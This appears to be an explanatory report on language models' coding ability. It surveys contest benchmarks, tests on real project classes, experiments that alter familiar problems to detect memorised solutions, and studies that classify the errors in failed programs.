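- Logic-heavy problems need a careful derivation in many steps. In one, the program counts the ways to divide a set of numbers into groups so that the differences between the largest and smallest number in each group add up to no more than a limit.
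- Observation-heavy problems depend on an insight, after which the code is short. One is about a game in which two players take turns repainting cells. Working out small cases by brute force reveals a pattern that repeats every 34 cells, and the solution then fits in twenty lines.

"Logic-heavy" here refers to mathematical derivation, a narrower category than code with many task-specific rules. The refund function is more like problems tagged "case work", where a program has to treat different situations separately. Zheng and colleagues placed those problems in the observation-heavy group.

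LiveCodeBench Pro grades the difficulty of problems with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem with the same rating as their own. Problems rated up to 2,000 count as easy, those up to 3,000 as medium and the rest as hard. The best of the 20 models in the main comparison, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83.1% of the easy problems and 53.5% of the medium ones. No model solved a hard problem. With ten attempts at each problem, o4-mini-medium, a version that reasons for less time, raised its rating from 1,793 to 2,334 but still solved no hard problems.

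Models generally did well on knowledge-heavy and logic-heavy problems, but most had ratings below 1,500 on several observation-heavy kinds, including game theory. On case work, every model except o4-mini-high was below 1,500, and o4-mini-high did much worse than it did on other kinds of problem. Zheng and colleagues read the programs and found that models often missed edge cases, the unusual inputs that need separate treatment.

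These results partly support the argument that familiar code is easier. Contest templates appear word for word in training data, and many derivations follow a known scheme even when the details are new. Models therefore had less trouble with long chains of logic than with unusual ideas or long lists of exceptions. Letting models reason before they answered helped most with combinatorics, the mathematics of counting, where it raised DeepSeek's rating by nearly 1,400 points. It helped little with most observation-heavy problems.

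Zheng and colleagues also compared 125 rejected programs by OpenAI's o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm and 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. Only the people made mistakes in setting initial values or formatting input and output. o3-mini usually failed by correctly implementing a wrong algorithm. Its programs also failed the examples printed in the problem statement in 45 more cases than the people's did, but o3-mini could not run its code. An agent with a terminal should catch most of these failures.

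### Contest results in 2026

Models have improved so much since mid-2025 that these scores are now mainly of historical interest. On LiveCodeBench Pro, o4-mini-high had a rating of 2,116. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, the model of that name has a rating of 2,887, up from 2,439 for its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. The standard Elo formula translates a rating into a chance of success:

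P(solve) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *r*)/400))

where *d* is the problem's rating and *r* is the contestant's. For a problem rated 3,000, where the hard tier begins, the chance is 0.6% for a contestant rated 2,116 and 34% for one rated 2,887. This is only a rough guide, because a model's skill varies by type of problem and Google DeepMind does not give a separate score for hard ones.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports pass@1 scores on LiveCodeBench Pro for several models with downloadable weights. The best, GLM-5.2, solved 83.8% of the problems, all difficulty levels combined.

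The original LiveCodeBench no longer separates strong models from one another. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a leaderboard dated 1 September, lists Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.52% and 71 of the 143 models above 80%. Vals AI, a company that tests models, has stopped running the benchmark on new releases because scores have levelled off. Fairly small models now score high too. On one version of the benchmark, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* lists 80.0% for a model with 31 billion parameters and 29.1% for a slightly smaller one from the previous generation.

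Differences of a few points on such a leaderboard may reflect the test set-up more than the models. Vals AI scored GLM-5.2 at 69.50%, well below the 83.8% that Ficek and colleagues measured on the harder benchmark. Answer length may be one reason, since GLM-5.2 used about 30,000 tokens per problem in Vals AI's test but an average of about 86,000 on Ficek and colleagues' olympiad problems.

Comparisons with people went out of date just as quickly. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 403 problems from 14 informatics olympiads, which are programming contests for school students. GPT-5 did best, at the 81.76th percentile of human contestants, and this was still the top result in the paper's July 2026 revision. According to the paper's plain-language summary, the hardest problems for models are those that need a clever new plan, especially one that splits the task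 into many connected parts.

That same month, an OpenAI system won the algorithm division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an annual contest in Japan for the world's best competitive programmers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. OpenAI sponsored the event, and its system competed in an exhibition match without internet access. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that two of the problems went unsolved by all 12 human finalists. Problems in this contest typically take a lot of thought and little code, like the observation-heavy problems on which models did worst a year earlier. One problem took the system about three hours.

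Ficek and colleagues at Nvidia ran their own system during the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 535.4 out of 600, above the best human contestant's 498.27 and the gold-medal threshold of 361.12. The run was unofficial and unsupervised, but the system had the same time limits as the contestants, no internet access, and at most 50 submissions per problem.

The system also used up to 760 graphics processors. It wrote 1,800 programs for each problem, starting with four rounds of 200. In each round, it submitted ten programs that differed from one another and used their scores to guide the next round. It then wrote another 1,000 programs, ran them on its own test inputs and submitted the ten most promising.

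The search and the feedback made a large difference. On the 2025 olympiad, a more general version of the model averaged 304 points out of 600 with a single program and 502 after five rounds of submissions. The single-program result is closer to the situation of a company that asks for a refund function, because the company has no judge to score each attempt unless someone has already written tests for its rules.

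Ficek and colleagues' experiments also suggest that a model can learn much of the reasoning needed for logic-heavy tasks without training against tests, by imitating examples that include the reasoning as well as the finished code. The researchers first trained a smaller model on 1.2 million worked solutions from a stronger model, which raised its pass@1 on LiveCodeBench Pro from 17.6% to 70.7%. Reinforcement learning with tests then added only 0.9 percentage points. The stronger model may, however, owe some of its own skill to reinforcement learning.

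### Invented classes and real ones

Contest problems and beginner exercises are self-contained, while most code at work has to fit into an existing project. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, on classes from real projects without showing them the rest of each project. A class is a unit of code that bundles data with the functions that work on it. The models received the skeleton of each class, with the names and inputs of its functions and any written descriptions, and had to fill in the code.

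The models passed 83.60–88.27% of the tests on 100 classes that researchers had invented for an earlier benchmark, and 24.59–33.60% on 400 classes from open-source projects. These are shares of individual tests, not of whole classes, so they are not comparable with pass@1.

Logical complexity explains little of this gap between invented and real classes. The real classes had an average cyclomatic complexity of about 4, less than half the LiveCodeBench average, although the two teams may have calculated complexity differently. Most of the gap remained in a statistical model that included the complexity and length of the generated code.

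For the invented classes, 72% of the errors were failed assertions, meaning that the code produced a wrong result in a test, while about 70% of the errors for the real classes were attribute and type errors. These occur when code uses an attribute that an object doesn't have, or a value of the wrong type. They normally stop the program with an error message, so an agent that runs its code should notice many of them.

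One of Rahman and colleagues' examples shows how little logic such a task may contain. The class belongs to an add-on for Django, a common framework for building websites, and records which subdomain a visitor requested, such as "shop" in shop.example.com. One of its functions only returns the result of `get_domain()`, which is defined outside the class. The skeleton describes what the function should return but does not mention `get_domain()`, so a model that sees only the skeleton has to invent a substitute. A programmer with access to the project could find `get_domain()` in seconds.

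Rahman and colleagues say they could not separate the difficulty of writing a class from the effect of missing context. Showing the models similar classes from other projects raised the share of tests passed by about 4 to 7 percentage points for five of the seven models, but only when the written descriptions were incomplete.

The tests may also check details that the skeleton left out, because a tool called Pynguin generated them automatically from the original classes. They covered 93.2% of the branches in the invented classes and only 58.7% in the real ones, although adjusting for coverage barely reduced the gap in scores. The low scores are therefore good evidence that models struggle to write code for a project they can't see, but much weaker evidence that agents do, since agents can read the project first.

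### Leaked answers, weak tests and complete instructions

A high benchmark score may partly reflect memorized solutions. The version of LiveCodeBench that Vals AI used contains only problems from 2025 or earlier, so models trained in 2026 may have seen published solutions. Such leakage can't explain the olympiad result of Ficek and colleagues, because their system ran before the problems became public. Zou and colleagues also found little sign of leakage when they compared problems by release date, familiarity and similarity to known code.

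Rahman and colleagues looked for a similar effect in real classes. Half of the classes came from a collection that developers often use to train models, and half came from projects created after the models' training data ended. Six of the seven models did about equally well on both halves, and the difference for the seventh was negligible. However, that collection consists of separate functions, so the models may never have seen the complete classes.

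Weak tests can inflate scores as well. Rahman and colleagues cite EvalPlus, an earlier study in which more thorough tests lowered HumanEval scores by 19.3–28.9%. Contest problems are less prone to this because accepting a wrong program would be unfair to the other contestants. LiveOIBench problems have an average of 60 official tests each. For LiveCodeBench Pro, Zheng and colleagues accepted only problems whose organisers had tried to get faulty or slow programs past the judge and had fixed the tests until none passed.

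Contest problems also come with complete instructions, including the permitted range of every input. The refund function would be an easy contest problem, and a model that can win an olympiad should have little trouble with it once someone has written down all the company's rules. Contest scores do not measure how the model handles a request that leaves out free trials or the rule that a coupon stays with the old plan.

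## Experiments that alter familiar programming problems

A model can solve a contest problem by working out an algorithm, or by recognising the problem and reproducing a solution it learned in training. Its pass@1 is the same either way. To tell the two apart, researchers take a problem with a known solution, change it so that the solution no longer works, and compare the model's scores on the two versions. A model that was reusing the old solution should do much worse on the new version. The difference matters for code like the refund function, which has no published solution for a model to reuse. These experiments are hard to interpret because the new version may also be harder than the original, or less clearly worded.

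### How AlgoBench breaks the old solution

*ALGOBENCH* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) started from 300 problems on contest and practice sites, each with a known algorithm. A language model drafted new versions using ten types of change. One type raises the permitted input size until the old program is too slow. Another lets the data change between queries. A third adds a condition that makes a shortcut fail. For example, a program can pick as many non-overlapping time slots as possible by repeatedly choosing the available slot that ends first. This rule fails if each slot has a type and the program may switch types only a few times.

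Song and colleagues then ran the original solution on each new problem and kept the problem only if that solution gave a wrong answer or ran out of time or memory. They checked a new reference solution against a slow, exhaustive program on at least 1,000 small random inputs. They also rejected new problems whose text was too close to the original or whose reference solution did not have the intended running time. Of 1,212 new problems, 347 were rejected because the original solution still worked, and 598 passed all the checks.

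### A worked pair

In one original problem, the program receives a fixed list of up to 100,000 numbers and must find the sums of various stretches of it. The standard solution, called prefix sums, stores running totals. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the totals are 3, 4, 8, 9, 14. The sum of the second to fourth numbers is the fourth total minus the first, or 9 − 3 = 6. Each sum takes one subtraction, however long the stretch is.

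The altered version has up to 200,000 numbers and 200,000 operations. Each operation either adds a value to every number in a stretch or finds the largest number in a stretch. If an operation adds 10 to the second and third numbers, the list becomes 3, 11, 14, 1, 5, and the largest of the second to fourth numbers is 14. Running totals cannot give this answer, because stretches with the same sum can have different maximums. For example, 1, 4, 1 and 2, 2, 2 both add up to 6. A program that goes through each stretch number by number gives correct answers but could need 40 billion steps.

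The new solution is a lazy segment tree. It divides the list into halves, quarters and so on, and stores the largest number in each block. To add 10 to a whole block, it raises the stored maximum by 10 and records the addition, which it applies to the smaller blocks inside only when a later operation needs them. The tree has about 18 levels and each operation visits a few blocks per level, so the program needs roughly ten million steps.

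Song and colleagues found that replacing an exhaustive search with a lazy segment tree was one of the easier changes for models. The altered problem is clearly harder than the original for people too, but the lazy segment tree is a standard contest technique, so a model can pass by replacing one template with another. Models did much worse, with a pass@1 of 22.6%, when a problem about a fixed network was changed so that connections appear and disappear.

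### How far scores fell

Song and colleagues report an average drop of 16.0% for five models, measured in percentage points. Pass@1 fell from 81.4% on the original problems to 65.4% on the altered ones, a relative fall of about 20%. The comparison used only 11 problems, so each problem counted for about 9 points. GPT-4o-mini lost 36.3 points and GPT-4o lost none.

In another comparison in the same paper, scores fell much further, by an average of 31.6 points for the same five models and 33.3 points for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which each attempted 52 problems. The table gives the scores. The "trap rate" is the share of a model's wrong programs that reuse the old algorithm.

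| Model | pass@1, original | pass@1, altered | Trap rate | Trap rate when shown the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.3% | 44.3% | 18.2% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 50.0% | 19.7% | 18.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.5% | 55.8% | 22.7% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 45.0% | 3.6% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.0% | 72.7% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.3% | 55.8% | 19.2% | 27.5% |
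| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.5% | 56.5% | 12.8% | 17.7% |

The two comparisons are hard to reconcile, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. GPT-4o's score, for example, drops by 26.9 points in one and not at all in the other.

The prompt for these scores also required the models to output only code. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning first, pass@1 on the altered problems rose from 55.8% to 69.9% for GPT-5.4 and from 56.5% to 74.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Part of the drop may therefore come from the models having no chance to identify what had changed before writing code.

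### Showing a model the original problem

Programming tools often search for similar code and add it to the model's input. Song and colleagues imitated this by showing each model the original problem and its solution, with a warning not to copy it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's trap rate, the share of its wrong programs that used the outdated algorithm, rose from 3.6% to 30.0%. Its pass@1 on the 11 problems was 63.6% with or without the original. With five attempts per problem, 20 of its 55 programs were wrong, so 30.0% is about six programs.

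The trap rate also rose for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, but their pass@1 rose by about 15 points. Reuse of the old algorithm fell slightly as a share of all attempts, from about 8.5% to 8.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 5.6% to 4.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The trap rate rose because the models made fewer errors of other kinds. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the trap rate fell. Similar code in the input can thus lead a model to an outdated solution, but it improved the two newest models' overall performance.

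### Old habits or harder problems

In AlgoBench, the largest permitted input grew more than 6,000-fold on average, and over a third of the altered problems analysed needed a different class of algorithm, so scores would probably fall even for a model that had never seen the originals. Song and colleagues compared the altered problems only with those originals. Separating the effect of greater difficulty from that of unfamiliarity would require new problems that are as hard as the altered ones but do not resemble any well-known problem.

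Some of their other results do suggest reuse. GPT-4o solved 82.4% of original problems published in 2020 but 63.8% of those from 2024, which it was less likely to have seen in training. On the altered versions, it scored about the same for both years (44.2% for 2020 and 40.7% for 2024), so the gap between original and altered problems shrank from 38.2 to 23.1 points. If the 2020 and 2024 problems were equally hard, exposure in training explains about 15 points of the larger gap. The remaining 23 points could arise because the altered problems were harder, or because the original problems used familiar techniques even when the problems themselves were new.

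Song and colleagues also read 400 of GPT-4o's failed programs and found that 42.3% used the old algorithm, 21.8% had the right general approach but were too slow, and only 9.0% had ordinary coding bugs. Difficulty alone does not explain why so many used the old algorithm, although a stuck programmer might also fall back on a familiar method.

Reuse can go unnoticed when the tests are weak. In one altered problem, a program had to choose items with the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Every sampled program passed the tests, but they all took items in order of value per unit of weight, which does not always give the greatest total. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, one item weighs 6 kg and is worth $60, and two others weigh 5 kg each and are worth $45 each. A program using this method takes the $60 item and has no room for another, while the two lighter items are worth $90 together.

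In *UniCode*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the causes by changing different parts of a problem in turn. They made 132 new problems from LiveCodeBench problems that models had previously solved well. Some changed only the story, so that a search for the longest rising sequence of numbers became a search for the longest period of growth in stock prices. Others had a new rule or larger inputs, or combined several ideas. Scores fell by an average of 31.2%. Some models did well with new stories, but all did much worse when the underlying logic changed.

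Rule changes provide the strongest evidence that models reuse familiar solutions, because some add almost no difficulty. For example, allowing a sequence to stay level when it previously had to rise at every step changes one comparison in the program from `>` to `>=`. Zheng and colleagues report that changed constraints consistently lowered scores. Larger inputs and combined ideas provide weaker evidence of reuse, since they make a problem harder for anyone. One original problem asked for the largest product of any group of numbers from a list of up to 13, so a program could try every group, at most 8,191 in total. The new version asked for the largest product of a group of a fixed size, chosen from up to 200 numbers. Some models still wrote programs that tried every group, although there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways to choose 100 numbers from 200.

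Experts also checked a sample of 113 generated problems for unclear rewrites and judged 98.2% of them valid. The main UniCode benchmark is a separate set of 492 problems. It is harder than a random sample of rewrites because the researchers discarded problems that all their baseline models had solved.

### When new wording helps

In *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) tried to change the presentation of 100 LeetCode problems without changing their logic. They added stories, turned problems into games, moved them to new settings, changed the examples or inserted irrelevant conditions. Some changes raised scores. The largest reported gain was 35.3 points, for Llama 3.1 8B with changed examples, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 42.1 points when the problems included irrelevant conditions.

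These figures do not match the paper's results by difficulty. Combining the results for easy, medium and hard problems gives Llama a gain of about 12 points instead of 35.3, and Claude a loss of about 64 points. Some changes helped in both sets of figures, but the size of the effect is unreliable.

The gains may arise partly because a rewrite can make the task clearer. Roh and colleagues found 11 problems that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved only after they added a condition meant to be distracting. That condition may have stated an assumption that the original left out. If so, the model already had the necessary skill and had failed because of the original wording.

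The experiment also shows that a badly rewritten problem can make a model appear to reason poorly. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the new versions. Another model rated how well each type of change preserved the original logic and gave the irrelevant conditions only 3.82 out of 10. In an additional test, the researchers reversed each problem's goal, for example from finding a maximum to finding a minimum, but many of the test cases still expected the original answer. As a result, some models failed after following the new instructions and some passed after ignoring them. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fall from 95.0% to 42.6% in this test is therefore weak evidence about its ability to adapt.

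*The Imitation Game* (2026) reports a similar mix of gains and losses on a related task, in which models had to work out the answer to a Codeforces problem themselves. According to the paper, models increasingly relied on memorised programming patterns as the problems got harder. Rewriting the problems as stories nearly stopped this and raised accuracy on hard problems, but slightly lowered accuracy on easy ones.

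Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, used small changes of wording to look for memorised benchmarks. They tested eight open models on 19 benchmarks for writing, repairing, testing and describing code. For each task, they paraphrased the instructions more heavily at each step, or renamed more variables. They recorded the largest fall in performance from one step to the next, assuming that performance drops suddenly when a model has memorised the answer and the question changes.

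StarCoder scored about 0.8 on APPS, a large collection of programming problems, far above its scores on other code-writing benchmarks. Its training data included APPS, so the method seems to have detected a real leak. But the training data also included CodeContest, another of the benchmarks, where StarCoder's score did not stand out. The models had low scores on Defects4J (0.2–0.4) and CVEFixes (below 0.1), two collections of real bugs and security fixes that researchers had long suspected of leaking into training data.

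Djiré and colleagues suggest that a low score does not rule out memorisation, because a model that has seen many copies of an item may learn to tolerate small changes to it. A high score may also mean that the model lacks the knowledge to solve the task reliably. Among the code-writing benchmarks, the beginner problems in MBPP tended to have the highest scores, so models were not most robust on simple tasks.

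### Changing only the numbers

Changing only a number in a programming question should leave it about as hard as before. Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson used this idea in *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs* to build Turbulence, a benchmark of 60 question templates with 100 versions each. One template asks for a function that adds up the even numbers in a list between two positions, such as 1 and 8. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, so models could not have memorised them. Two experienced programmers then tried one version of every template, and the researchers reworded ten templates and corrected the tests for ten as a result.

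Each of 22 models answered every question five times at each of two randomness settings. The best models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a median accuracy above 95% across the templates, but each did far worse than usual on 9 to 14 of the 60. Even when one correct answer out of five was enough, the best models did unusually badly on 8 to 13 templates.

These tasks are about as template-like as code can be, yet Honarvar and colleagues found that models often solved some versions of a template but not others. Unclear wording probably doesn't explain this, since the versions were worded the same way. Difficulty may still vary a little, because some versions are edge cases. For example, code asked to return all elements between positions 0 and 1, not counting either, should return an empty list. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well no longer have this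 problem.

In *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also changed values, but in the tests of real Python projects. The models read a test and the project files it used, then predicted the result the test should expect; they did not write code. An automated tool changed the test inputs and ran the unchanged project code to find the new correct results.

All seven models scored lower on the rewritten tests, by 3.0 to 8.8 percentage points. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, fell from 69.1% to 65.0%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to memorisation, but they also instructed their tool to design more complex tests, including edge cases and different data types. In one of their examples, the new test replaced a valid input with an invalid one, so the models had to follow a different path through the code.

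The drops were also much smaller when the models received files found by a search instead of exactly the files they needed. With the shorter of two search results, the largest drop was 2.5 points, and one model did slightly better on the rewritten tests. If memory of the original tests were the main cause, the drops would probably have been larger with search results, because models would rely more on memory when they had less of the relevant code. Greater complexity therefore seems at least as likely to explain the drops.

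*From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026) describes a stricter way to rewrite project code. The method changes the facts that determine the answer but keeps the same sequence of library calls, so that a model has to follow an equally long chain of reasoning. The correct answers come from running the altered code.

### The newest models

Of the models named in these experiments, only GPT-5.4 was released in 2026, and other models have since overtaken it. The contest results from later in 2026 suggest that stronger systems are much better at unfamiliar problems, but contests do not test whether a model is misled when a problem closely resembles an old one.

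*E2E-SWE* (2026) used a different method to test more recent models. Agents had to build software from a specification based on a public project, and the researchers measured how many 12-token sequences in the agents' code also appeared in the original project. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 showed the strongest signs of memorisation, but a large overlap was far from a guarantee that the software worked. Because the specifications matched the original projects, the experiment does not show whether these models would have changed remembered code to meet different requirements.

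## What inspection of wrong programs shows

A pass@1 score counts a program that lacks one import line and a program that solves the wrong problem as the same failure. To tell them apart, researchers sort the faults in failed programs by hand or with a language model. If models are weakest at logic, most faults should be in conditions and algorithms. Some studies found this and others found mostly mistakes in routine lines, largely because the studies collected different kinds of failure.

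### The first catalogues

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, read 557 wrong solutions to HumanEval problems, written by six models from 2022 and 2023. Of these, 18 came from GPT-4, 42 from GPT-3.5, and the rest from four smaller models that solved between 12% and 34% of the problems. The researchers ran the failing tests, stepped through the code to find each fault, and labelled it by meaning and by location. They used 13 labels for meaning, such as a missing condition or a wrong constant, and 14 for location, such as an `if` statement or the inputs to a function call.

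Classifying errors takes judgement. When readers first compared their labels, they agreed poorly on how to classify errors by meaning (Fleiss' kappa of 0.37) because their list of error types was incomplete. After they revised the list, kappa rose to 0.91. The labelling took about 328 hours.

The most common semantic errors were incorrect conditions and code that took the wrong approach altogether. When errors were classified by location, more than 40% were whole blocks of code that were wrong or missing. Most of the wrong programs compiled, so only a test or a careful reader would catch the errors. In one task, GPT-4 had to count the sentences that start with the word "I", but its program checked only for the letter, so it would also count a sentence starting with "It". Readers also found 19 wrong programs that had passed every HumanEval test. One, by GPT-3.5, converts numbers to another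 base but returns an empty string for zero.

All six models failed more often on tasks with longer instructions and longer solutions. When the instructions ran to more than 150 words, 64% of the failures were what Wang and colleagues call garbage code, such as an empty function. The link between length and failure had almost disappeared in the newer models that Sharifloo and colleagues tested in 2025.

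*A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (2024) examined two of the best models then available and listed 17 kinds of mistake other than syntax errors, along with six underlying reasons. Earlier studies had missed ten of the 17, which suggests that such lists depend heavily on the models and tasks chosen. GPT-4 could identify the reasons for mistakes fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.78 (1 is perfect, and both missed and false labels lower the score). Later researchers have relied on this ability to sort far more programs than people could read.

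### Tasks that no model solved

Sharifloo and colleagues gave six models 865 benchmark tasks, 114 of which all six failed. The researchers read the programs and the failed tests for each of these tasks and found four patterns.

Sometimes the models mistook the task for a different class of problem. In other cases, they chose a suitable approach but left out a step or got one wrong. For example, their programs for forecasting sales processed the data and fitted a regression correctly, but did not account for a trend that changes direction. The models also missed edge cases. When they had to convert the files in a folder to CSV, their programs ignored files in subfolders. Some programs computed the right answer but returned it in the wrong format, such as 23 without the quotation marks that a contest problem required.

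| | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that no model solved | 1 | 2 | 35 | 76 |
| Wrong class of problem | 1 | 0 | 20 | 24 |
| Flawed or incomplete algorithm | 0 | 1 | 31 | 35 |
| Missed edge case | 0 | 1 | 1 | 27 |
| Wrong output format | 0 | 0 | 10 | 32 |

The patterns add up to more than the number of tasks because the models often failed the same task in different ways.

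A flawed algorithm contributed to 31 of the 35 failures on the contest problems in LiveCodeBench, as one would expect of logic-heavy code with a complete specification. On the library tasks in BigCodeBench-Hard, wrong formats (42% of tasks) and missed edge cases (36%) were nearly as common as flawed algorithms (46%). Many of these failures have little to do with reasoning. For example, someone who asks for "the files in a folder" may or may not want those in its subfolders, and a model that can't ask them has to guess.

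Tasks that every model failed are also an unusual sample. Strong and weak models alike will fail a test that checks an unstated detail, so defective tasks are probably much more common among these 114 than among the tasks that only some models failed. The labels are also open to doubt, because the paper doesn't report how often its readers agreed. Only one contest problem is labelled "missed edge case", although Zheng and colleagues found in LiveCodeBench Pro that models often missed edge cases. Readers who had already found a wrong algorithm may not have listed missed edge cases as well.

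### The nested brackets

Task 132 is the only HumanEval task that all six models failed. The function receives a string of square brackets and must return "true" if some valid subsequence of it has one pair of brackets nested inside another. A subsequence is what remains after deleting any number of characters and keeping the rest in order. Every valid arrangement with a nested pair contains `[[]]` as a subsequence, so the function only needs to check whether the string has two opening brackets with two closing brackets somewhere after them.

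A much more familiar exercise asks whether the brackets in a string balance, meaning that every opening bracket has its own closing bracket. The standard solution uses a stack, a list that grows by one item at each opening bracket and shrinks by one at each closing bracket. According to Sharifloo and colleagues, all the models used this method and returned "true" as soon as they found one bracket inside another. With only one kind of bracket, a program needs to track only the height of the stack, so the approach amounts to something like this:

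```python
def is_nested(s):
    depth = 0
    for ch in s:
        if ch == "[":
            depth += 1
        elif depth > 1:
            return True
        elif depth == 1:
            depth -= 1
    return False
```

A correct function can simply look for the four characters in order:

```python
def is_nested(s):
    found = 0
    for ch in s:
        if found < 4 and ch == "[[]]"[found]:
            found += 1
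    return found == 4
```

Given `[[]`, the stack version has two brackets open when it reaches the closing one, so it returns "true". The right answer is "false", because the string has only one closing bracket. Given `[][]]`, the stack version never has more than one bracket open, so it returns "false". The right answer is "true", because deleting the second character leaves `[[]]`.

The faulty function has a cyclomatic complexity of 5 and the correct one has 4, so the models did not fail because the logic was too intricate. They wrote the more complicated program because it resembled a well-known one. Song and colleagues deliberately produced the same kind of error in AlgoBench, but nobody had altered this task to mislead a model. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so the models had probably seen a correct solution during training. The task's wording may have contributed, since a person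 who read "subsequence" loosely could make the same mistake.

A model could fail on the refund function in a similar way. Many billing services prorate the full price of a plan, so a program that did the same would look normal even though it ignored the company's rule about coupons.

### 86,726 compile errors and crashes

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, studied failures on a much larger scale. Seven models wrote solutions to 1,651 contest-style problems in C++, Java, C and Rust. In all four languages, a compiler translates the code before it runs and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. The researchers kept the 86,726 programs that did not compile (52,669) or crashed during a test (34,057), and GPT-4.1-mini labelled their errors. On 600 examples that experts had also labelled, its labels exactly matched theirs 81–91% of the time, depending on the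 language and the type of failure.

Most compile errors involved routine parts of the code. In C++, 56.6% were missing imports, the lines that make standard functions available. The share was only 8.1% in Java, which makes its most basic functions available automatically. Mismatched types, such as a whole number where text is required, made up about 43% of compile errors in both Java and Rust. Rust had nearly twice as many compile errors as any other language. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that this is partly because Rust has strict rules and partly because it appears less often in training data, which fits the argument that unfamiliar code is harder for models to write.

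The compiler catches every missing import that matters, and newer models rarely leave one out. In C++, Qwen2.5 14B made 1,331 such errors and GPT-4.1-mini made 198, while gpt-oss-120b, the most recent of the seven models, made one. So although import lines are about as template-like as code can be, these figures don't show that models are weakest at boilerplate. All seven models are now well behind the best ones, and none could compile its code while working, as a coding agent can.

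The mix of errors changed with difficulty. From the easiest to the hardest of four levels, missing imports fell from 38.9% to 25.7% of compile errors. Out-of-bounds errors, which occur when a program reads past either end of a list, rose from 36.1% to 48.3% of crashes. Recursion errors, which typically occur when a function calls itself too many times, rose from 2.1% to 7.6%. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that harder problems mainly cause failures in coordinating the parts of a program.

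However, these are shares of the errors, not error rates, so they do not show how much more often models fail on hard problems. A share can also rise because another one falls. Mistakes in reading a program's input dropped from 25.8% to 10.9% of crashes. If those mistakes are excluded, out-of-bounds errors rise only from 48.7% to 54.2% of the remaining crashes, less than half the original increase.

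The models also had up to two more attempts after receiving feedback on a failed program. For missing imports, the error disappeared in about 80% of cases, but only 12.4% of the programs then passed all their tests. Crashes were harder to repair. Fewer than a tenth of crashes of any type led to a correct program, and most of the new versions crashed again or did not compile. Roughly a fifth to a third, depending on the type of crash, ran to the end but gave a wrong answer, which, unlike a crash, only a test or a reader can find.

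### The same fault in another language

Whether a fault causes a crash depends partly on the programming language. Numeric overflow, where the result of a calculation is too large for the space that holds it, caused 44.0% of the crashes in Rust but 3.8% in C++, 4.9% in C and 5.4% in Java. The models probably made the mistake in all four languages, but Rust's debugging mode stops a program when a number overflows, while the other languages usually let it continue with a wrong number.

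The refund function would have this problem in Java if its values were ordinary 32-bit integers, which go up to 2,147,483,647. In the earlier example without a coupon, the price difference is 3,000 cents and ten days are 864,000 seconds. Their product, 2,592,000,000, exceeds the limit, so Java wraps it around to −1,702,967,296. Dividing by the 2,592,000 seconds in a thirty-day month gives −657. The customer would be charged $6.57 instead of receiving $10, even though the function's conditions and formula are correct. The Python version doesn't have this problem because Python's integers are limited only by the computer's memory.

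Mistakes in reading input follow the same pattern. They caused 25.8% of crashes in Java and 22.2% in Rust, but 4.3% in C++ and 1.2% in C. The usual input functions in C and C++ skip blank space, so a program that misreads its input may keep running with the wrong values.

Nogueira and colleagues left out programs that ran but gave wrong results, because labelling them would require judging what each program was supposed to do. As a result, the same overflow counts as an error in Rust but often not in Java. The study therefore provides little evidence about the balance between logic errors and routine ones. It does show that code that runs without crashing can contain many of the faults that cause crashes in other languages.

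### Faults that developers noticed

Contest problems have no users, existing code or company rules. For a broader picture, *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Bavota, 2026) draws on three sources from real work. The first is 914 commits (saved changes to a project) whose messages seemed to attribute the problem they fixed to AI-generated code, which the researchers checked by hand to remove false matches. They also analysed 299 conversations about code between developers and an AI tool that showed signs of a mistake, and interviewed 20 practitioners and researchers.

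The resulting list has 87 types of issue, many more than the 13 kinds of meaning error in the HumanEval catalogue, partly because Bavota includes quality problems as well as code that does the wrong thing. The number of types does not show how often each one occurs. The commits and conversations contain only problems that somebody noticed and attributed to AI.

DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, looked at finished applications instead. Its *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026) describes tests of five tools, including Claude, Cursor and Replit, as they stood in November 2025. The nine categories include mismatches with business logic, data management errors, poor exception handling, security holes and repeated code. Missing imports and undeclared variables, which were very common in the programs that Nogueira and colleagues collected, have no category of their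 own. One would expect this from tools that can run their code and read the error messages.

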